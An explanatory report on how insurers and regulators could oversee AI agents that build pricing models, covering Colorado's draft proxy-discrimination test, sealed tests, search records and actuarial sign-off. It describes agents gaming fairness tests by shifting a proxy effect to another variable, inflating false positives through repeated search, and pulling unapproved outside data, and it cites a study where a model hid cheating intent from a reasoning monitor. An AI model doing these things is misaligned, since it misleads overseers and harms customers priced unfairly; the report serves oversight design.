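Colorado drafted a testing rule for life insurers in 2023 that combines all these elements. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* covers insurers that use outside data such as credit histories or shopping habits, or models based on them. It sets out these steps for premiums:

1. The insurer estimates each customer's race or ethnicity with BIFSG, as Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander or white.
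2. It fits a regression for the premium per $1,000 of coverage. It may control for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. If a group's difference from white customers is statistically significant at the 5% level, the insurer checks whether it is at least 5% of the average premium.
4. If so, the insurer fits regressions with all its variables, one without race and one with it, and compares the weights on the outside data.
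5. If the weight on any of those variables differs, the draft deems the variable unfairly discriminatory and the insurer has to fix the problem.

A similar procedure applies to decisions to approve or reject applicants, with a limit of five percentage points. Insurers would repeat the tests every year. Colorado had still not adopted any testing rule when it reissued its guidance in June 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

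Because the draft starts with a significance test, it favors small insurers. Suppose an insurer has a true gap of 10%, twice the limit, but so few customers that the standard error is 8%. It has about a 76% chance of getting a non-significant result, in which case the draft requires no further testing. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) raised the sample-size problem in its comments on the draft. It also noted that insurers would get different results depending on which census data they used for BIFSG and whether they assigned each person to one group or used the probabilities.

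The list of controls is also controversial. The Academy asked why it left out health history, an accepted factor in life insurance. If one group has worse health on average, an insurer could fail the first regression even if its prices have no proxy effect. Failing that regression only leads to the comparison of weights, but that comparison has its own problems.

The comparison has no minimum size, so a shift of one cent would count. The Academy warned that adding a variable to a regression often changes the other weights, even when there is no bias. The test can also miss a large proxy effect. The draft requires a regression of the premium on all the insurer's variables. If the insurer's formula is a simple sum of those variables, the regression will reproduce it exactly, and adding race will change nothing. A simple model full of proxies could therefore pass, while a complicated model could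 fail because a straight-line regression fits it badly.

### When an agent can consult the test

An insurer could let its agent run a fairness test during the search and drop models that fail. This would help the agent find fairer models but make a pass less meaningful. An equivalence test at the usual 5% level gives a model whose gap is exactly at the margin a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the agent tests k such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

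| Unfair models tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 40 | 87% |
| 100 | 99% |

This kind of selection can make an unfair model look fair. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to equalize approval rates for men and women. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had an average gap in approval rates between men and women of 20 percentage points, about twice the average for the other types. On its best division, the gap was only 6.7 points, which made it look like the fairest of the four.

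The table probably overstates the risk from a single agent, because an agent tends to produce similar candidates and usually tests them on the same data. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports a test of eleven language models as data analysts. Each model analyzed 240 experiments from which the researchers had removed any real effect, so every significant result was a false alarm. The models searched for a method of analysis over ten rounds and saw the result after each one. Their false alarm rates were between 9.6% and 12.5%, compared with the intended 5%. Ten independent attempts would have given a rate of 40%, so the ten rounds raised the rate about as much as two or three independent attempts would have.

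Agents may also be less inclined to search for a favorable result than this arithmetic assumes. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose, among defensible methods, the one whose result best matched a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and both increases could be due to chance. But a pricing agent's software automatically keeps whichever candidate passes, so selection happens even if the language model has no preference.

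A model is also less likely to pass by luck when its true gap is large and the test is precise. With a margin of $20 and a standard error of $6, a model with a true gap of $30 has about a 0.05% chance of passing, and 40 independent attempts would raise that to only 2%. With a large sample, the models that pass by luck are therefore mostly those with gaps close to the margin.

A more serious problem is that an agent can learn to pass the test without removing the proxy effect. Suppose the agent in the invented population starts with a model that uses the commute and the email provider, and the parity test shows a gap of $53. The agent drops the email provider and refits the model. The new price depends only on the commute, so the gap is zero, but the charge for a long commute rises back to $220. The model would pass again on any new sample.

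### Sealed tests, limited attempts and fresh data

To prevent passes by luck, the insurer can use separate practice and final tests. The agent could run the practice test as often as it liked. When it finished, someone else would run a sealed final test on different customers and keep the result from the agent. The customer profiles should also be secret. If an agent knew that the auditor always asked for the price of a 30-year-old teacher, it could reach the target by adjusting only that price.

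Black and colleagues suggest that regulators keep such a test population themselves. They warn that developers have fitted their models to hidden test sets by submitting many entries, so the regulator should replace the data regularly or use several sets. They also recommend that companies specify their tests in advance and record every analysis they run. When an agent builds the model, the software should keep that record automatically and include the models that failed.

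A test plan written in advance offers little protection if the insurer already has the test data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that preregistration works because scientists commit to a method before they collect the data, but anyone can run an analysis with an existing language model, look at the result and revise the method straight away. An insurer could likewise try 40 pricing models in private and then file a plan to test the one that passed.

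Some insurers will need more than one attempt at the sealed test, because a model that fails may be easy to fix. The insurer or regulator can allow for this by making each attempt stricter. With five attempts at a 1% level, the total chance of passing a model at or beyond the margin stays at or below 5%. The stricter test needs about 62% more profiles to keep the same chance of passing a fair model.

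A limit on attempts need not prevent a thorough search. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, studied companies that retrain a model many times and keep the version with the smallest gap between groups. They developed a rule for when a company can reasonably stop, based on an estimate of how much another attempt could help. On credit and housing data, each new model after about the sixtieth reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. But they repeated the same random training procedure each time, and an agent that invents new features might keep finding improvements for longer.

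Testing on new data gives the strongest protection, because nobody can fit a model to policies that don't exist yet. The insurer would freeze the model, wait for new customers and then test it on them. In the experiment with eleven language models, freezing each method before the next batch of data arrived reduced the false alarm rate to between 5.4% and 7.9%. The rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1% when the researchers reanalyzed the complete data with the same methods and reported the most significant result. An insurer that waited for new data but chose among several models after they arrived would therefore lose much of the benefit. For car insurance, collecting new quotes might take days, but comparing them with claims could take a year or more.

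An insurer can also measure how much its own agent's search distorts the test. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes resetting a coding agent and replaying its work on resampled data, to detect and correct for choices of analysis that depended on the results. An insurer could adapt this by running its agent repeatedly on simulated customers with a known proxy effect and counting how often the final model passes. If it passed in 30% of runs, the insurer could not rely on the test's nominal 5% error rate.

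None of these precautions would catch the agent that dropped email provider from its model and moved the whole proxy effect to commute length. To catch it, the sealed test would also have to compare what the insurer charges for a long commute with how much a long commute adds to expected claims, as estimated by a regression that includes the protected attribute.

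## Records, approval and legal responsibility for a model an agent built

By late 2026, US insurance regulators had mostly not specified which statistical tests insurers should run for proxy effects. Their newer AI rules cover who approves a model, what data it uses, how the insurer checked it and what records it can show an examiner. The insurer is responsible for its prices whether an employee, a vendor or an agent built the model. But regulators wrote these rules mainly for finished models, and an agent may discard hundreds of candidates before it delivers one.

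### Colorado's attestation without a required test

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* applies to insurers that use outside data about consumers, or models based on such data. It has covered life insurers since November 2023, and car insurers and health benefit plans since October 15, 2025. It does not cover home insurance. For car insurers, outside data includes credit scores, locations, purchasing habits, home ownership and telematics.

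These insurers need a system of controls for finding out whether the data and models could lead to unfair discrimination by race. The board or one of its committees must oversee it. The insurer also has to keep several records that would matter for a model an agent built:

- an up-to-date inventory of the outside data and models it uses, with version control;
- an explanation of every material change to that inventory;
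- a description of its tests for unfair discrimination, with the results and any corrections;
- a description of how it monitors models for drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions change.

Each year an officer must sign a report of no more than ten pages attesting that the company complies. If the officer can't attest to this, the company must submit a plan to correct the problem. The company keeps all of this responsibility even when it uses a vendor's model.

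Colorado currently waives the description of tests because it has not adopted its draft testing rule. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing their tests in two annual reports and said it would expect a description in later ones. The version reissued in June 2026 extends the waiver to car and health insurers and sets no end date for it, according to ResourcePro. An officer can therefore attest to a system for detecting discrimination without describing any tests. The regulation's duty to correct discrimination also depends on tests the state has not yet specified, although Colorado's general ban on unfair discrimination still applies.

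Colorado also dropped some requirements it had proposed. According to the law firm Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), an earlier draft would have required insurers to document an evaluation of their outside data for bias and to give customers a clear explanation of how a model contributed to a decision against them. The final version requires only enough information for the customer to "take meaningful action".

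An agent could put an insurer in breach of this regulation by accident. A company that uses no outside data is exempt from most of it, but an officer must attest every year that the company uses none, and the company must file a report before it starts using any. If an agent with internet access added purchasing data by zip code to the pricing model, the officer's statement would become false without anyone at the company deciding to use outside data. Restricting the agent to approved tables would prevent this.

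### New York's search for alternatives

New York's Department of Financial Services issued its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. The letter covers both outside data and AI systems in underwriting and pricing. It applies to all insurers authorized to write insurance in the state, according to the law firm Locke Lord. It describes an assessment in three steps:

1. The insurer checks whether the data or system has a disproportionate adverse effect on similar customers or on a protected class.
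2. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation.
3. If there is one, the insurer searches for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet its business needs.

Lawyers describe the letter's legal force differently. Alston & Bird (2024) call the assessment mandatory and say insurers must document it. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the state issued the letter as guidance, but that it signals what the department will enforce. The difference may matter little to insurers, because the letter explains how the department interprets laws that already bind them.

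The third step suits an agent, which produces many alternative models anyway. Its discarded candidates could show that the insurer searched thoroughly, but also that it passed over a better option. Suppose the filed model in the invented population charges $220 for a long commute, and the agent's record includes a candidate that charged $100 and had an average squared error only 0.04% higher. The insurer would need a good reason for rejecting that candidate. A company might prefer not to keep such records, so a regulator that wants them will probably have to require them.

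New York also expects insurers to give customers more detail than Colorado does. Debevoise points out that the letter requires an insurer to give details of all the information behind a higher rate, including its source. This is easy for a rating factor like a recent accident, but if an agent combined six columns into one feature, the insurer would have to trace the feature back to those columns before it could tell the customer anything useful.

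### What examiners may ask

In December 2023 the NAIC, the state regulators' association, adopted a model bulletin on AI, which is a template that each state can issue as its own guidance. In it, the NAIC asks insurers to maintain a written program of controls for their AI systems, covering governance, risk management and vendors.

The association has since developed questions for examiners to use when checking those controls. The fall 2026 draft of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four parts, which cover the number of AI systems a company uses, its controls, its high-risk models and the types of data behind them. States can choose which parts to use. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that regulators dropped an earlier name, the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool", to reduce confusion about its purpose. The supplement is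 not a certification, a rating or a new law.

According to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, took part in a trial of the tool planned for March to September 2026. The goal is to adopt a final version at the NAIC's fall meeting, according to minutes of an August meeting (NAIC, 2026).

The draft counts GLMs as machine learning models and warns that they can cause unfair discrimination too. It also defines agentic AI as systems that pursue objectives over multiple steps without needing human input at each one. That definition is new, according to a staff summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*.

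But the draft could easily miss an agent that builds an ordinary pricing model. Companies count their GLMs separately from their "generative/agentic" models, so an insurer could report a GLM without mentioning the agent that built it. It is unclear whether the agent should be counted too, because the draft includes ratemaking in its definition of a system with direct consumer impact but says the term has "less applicability" to tools for internal analytics. Companies are later asked whether they or a third party developed each high-risk model, and an insurer whose agent built the model could truthfully name itself. The detailed questions also cover only models in production, which leaves out every candidate the agent discarded. Regulators could close much of this gap by asking whether an AI system chose any of the variables or the form of the model, and how many candidates it tried.

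### Federal and European duties

Federal law adds relatively little for car insurance, which states mainly regulate. Home insurance is different because of the Fair Housing Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that people can sue under that law over policies with a disparate impact, without proving intent to discriminate. The federal housing department had said in 2013 that disparate-impact liability applied to home insurance, which insurers disputed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision, so the order reduced the risk of federal enforcement more than the risk of private lawsuits.

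A separate executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". But *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that the White House had not indicated that it had sued any state under the order. The White House also said it would not target state laws that protect consumers.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems used to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not those used for car and home insurance. The duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, checking training data for bias, keeping technical documentation and automatic logs, and having people oversee the system. Insurers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026,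 but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

The AI Act's logging duty covers events that occur while a system operates. If an agent builds a life insurance model and the insurer then uses only the finished model, logs of the prices it sets would contain no record of how the agent chose the model's variables. The insurer would have to cover those choices in its technical documentation.

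### Complaints about too little oversight and too much

Consumer advocates want rights that customers can use themselves. At a regulators' meeting described in materials from the NAIC (2025), the consumer advocate Peter Kochenburger worried about delays to a possible model law on AI. He was particularly concerned about the right to review and correct the information insurers use. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, an industry group, replied that insurers saw no need for a model law and preferred further guidance.

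Kochenburger's concern also applies to existing records. Colorado and the NAIC treat what companies submit as confidential, so customers and outside researchers can't check it. Examiners are probably the only people outside the company who can ask about an agent.

Insurers' complaints are mostly about cost and uncertainty. In a joint letter, ACLI and other trade associations (2025) objected that the trial of the examiners' questions was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, and had no set length. They also feared that several states would ask for the same information and that companies could face penalties based on their answers. The later draft addresses the concern about duplicate requests by letting regulators accept answers a company has already given to another state.

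The life insurers' association went further in its comments. ACLI (2025) asked regulators to delete the questions about data, calling them too burdensome and in places unclear. It also asked them to exclude algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions. That exclusion could have covered a GLM whose table of multipliers an actuary had approved, even though the table determines what each customer pays. The fall draft still includes GLMs and the questions about data.

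The complaint about vagueness is strongest in Colorado, where officers have to attest to controls without knowing which test the state will use. The complaint about cost is weaker for a model that an agent built, because the software that runs the agent can automatically list the data sources the agent used, though people would still have to review the list.

In November 2026, California's insurance department began a survey of how insurers use and oversee AI, with answers due on December 30. It also scheduled a public workshop for December 15 and plans to use both to decide whether it needs further safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

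### A record of the whole search

At the August meeting of the NAIC working group, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, said a company should be able to show that it has tested an agent's permissions, that it logs the agent's actions in enough detail to reconstruct them, and that a person has the authority to stop the agent or reverse what it did. He said that agents in insurance were mostly still in early trials, often in low-stakes jobs such as answering common questions.

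He was speaking about agents in general. For one that builds a pricing model, a useful record would contain the following:

| Part of the record | Contents | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted data | Every table the agent could read, with its date and source | Whether forbidden or outside data was within reach |
| Derived features | The original columns and the code that combined them | Whether a feature could be a proxy |
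| Candidates | The code and score of every model, or the reason for rejecting it | How many models the agent tried, and what it gave up |
| Selection rule | The score, limits and tie-breaks, fixed before the search | Whether the insurer followed its own rule |
| Agent setup | Language model version, instructions, tools and limits on the search | Whether the insurer has changed something it approved |
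| Fairness tests | Every result, including failures | Whether the model passed after many attempts |
| Human decisions | Who approved or overruled something, when and why | Whether anyone exercised judgment |

The record should include the agent's setup, because changing it can change the result even if the language model stays the same. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which giving AI models ten times as much computing budget improved their performance on multi-step cyberattacks by 59%, with no retraining. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. An agent allowed to try 3,000 features instead of 300 will likewise have more chances to find a proxy, so increasing its search budget should require a new approval.

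As with the register of features, the software should write this record, and the agent should not be able to edit it. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before, a short code that changes if anyone alters the earlier text. Deleting a candidate from the middle of the record would then be obvious. A company could still run the agent ten times and keep only the record it likes best. To prevent that, the company could register each run with its compliance department or an outside auditor before the run starts.

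### Reproducing the result

A reviewer should be able to rerun the final program on the stored data and get the same prices. Repeating the whole search is harder, because a language model can respond differently to the same request and its developer may withdraw it. But if the record includes the code for every candidate model, the reviewer can rerun those programs, recalculate their scores and apply the selection rule without using the language model. This should produce the same final model.

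Rerunning every candidate may be impractical, but rerunning a random sample can detect widespread errors in the record. Suppose an agent tried 400 candidates and the record is wrong about 20 of them. A reviewer who reran 60 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. If the record is wrong about only one candidate, the chance is 15%. Because a sample can easily miss a single false entry, the reviewer should always rerun the final model and its closest competitors, where one such entry could change which model is chosen.

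### Rejecting violations before comparing scores

Rule-breaking models often score best, as in the airline experiment, where the seven highest-scoring runs all broke the data rules. An insurer could rank all its candidates by score and choose the highest-ranked one that complies. If the list were finished and the compliance check perfectly reliable, this would select the same model as removing the rule-breaking models first.

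The timing of compliance checks matters a great deal during a search because the agent builds each new program from an earlier one. Suppose an agent that tries 30 programs adds a forbidden census table on ethnicity in the fifth, and the score improves. An agent like AIDE would usually make its next change to that program, so most or all of the remaining 25 could depend on the forbidden table. If the insurer checks only at the end, its best compliant model may be the fourth program. If the software rejects the fifth program immediately, the agent can use its other 25 attempts to improve permitted models.

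Checking late also makes compliance seem to hurt a model's score more than it does. The insurer would be comparing a rule-breaking model that the agent had refined for 25 rounds with a compliant one that it had abandoned after four. A manager who saw that difference might look for a reason to make an exception. It is better to record a forbidden program's code and the reason for its rejection, but never calculate its score.

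This works for rules that software can check without looking at claims, such as a ban on unapproved tables or unregistered features. The insurer can enforce these rules at every step and still save the sealed statistical test for the end.

### Written reasoning as evidence

An insurer may want to keep the reasoning that language models often write out before they act. A plan to "group surnames by likely ethnicity" could serve as evidence of intent, as MetLife's memos did, but the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that there was no intent.

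In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalized a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide the intention and still cheated often. Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated any improvement.

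An insurer could create a similar problem by rejecting every candidate whose plan mentions race. This filter would probably remove some real violations, but it would also remove plans that mention race for a good reason, such as to warn that a column looks like a proxy. A program that sorted colleges into "type A" and "type B" without explanation would pass the filter. The comparison with OpenAI's result is imperfect because that result came from training, which changes the model itself, whereas a filter on plans only changes which programs the agent keeps. Still, an agent that can see why its plans failed could also learn within a single run to leave certain words out.

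A safer policy is to accept or reject programs based on their code, data and prices, and to use the agent's written reasoning only to decide what to investigate. The insurer should not penalize the agent for reporting a possible proxy, because that would discourage the warnings the insurer most needs.

### What a named actuary can vouch for

US actuaries follow professional standards as well as the law. Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12 covers risk classification, and the American Academy of Actuaries summarized its criteria in 2024, when the standard was under revision. A rating characteristic should be related to the expected outcome, though the actuary need not show that it causes that outcome. It should also rest on observable facts, be hard for customers to manipulate and comply with the law. The email provider in the invented population predicts claims and is an observable fact.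 Anyone can change email provider, but the criteria would probably still allow it unless the law prohibited it. The Academy adds that a variable can meet all the criteria and still be unjust, which an actuary may need to consider because of the profession's responsibility to the public.

Under Standard No. 56 on modeling, as adopted in 2019, an actuary may rely on a model that others developed, but should make a reasonable attempt to understand its purpose, how it generally works, what it is most sensitive to, and its main strengths and weaknesses. The actuary doesn't need to have watched the developers work, and by the same logic could sign off on an agent's model without having watched the agent search for it.

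But an actuary can ask a colleague why a variable is in the model and judge whether the answer is honest and competent, while an agent's answer may not describe what determined its choices. Reading the full record instead is not realistic, since ten minutes on each of 400 candidates would take about 67 hours.

The actuary can vouch for some things with confidence and not for others:

| Statement | What the actuary would need |
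|---|---|
| The filed multipliers produce the prices | A rerun of the final program |
| The agent used only permitted data | Enforced access limits and the software's log |
| Each charge matches the factor's own link to cost | Claims data that include the protected attribute |
| No less discriminatory model was available | Impossible to establish; the actuary can report only which alternatives the agent tried |
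| The agent did not choose a variable because it tracked race | Impossible to establish from the record; a test can measure the proxy effect itself |

A general statement that "a qualified actuary reviewed the model" hides these differences. Imsirovic said that insurers most often answer governance questions by saying that a human is involved. Imsirovic also said that a company should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. An actuary who has approved every model an agent delivered may have received only sound models, or may have lacked the time or authority to reject one.

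The actuary who signs the approval should say which claims the evidence supports. If the insurer has no data on the protected attribute, the actuary can still confirm that the agent used only permitted data and that the prices can be reproduced. The actuary should also state plainly in the approval that nobody has tested the model for proxy effects.
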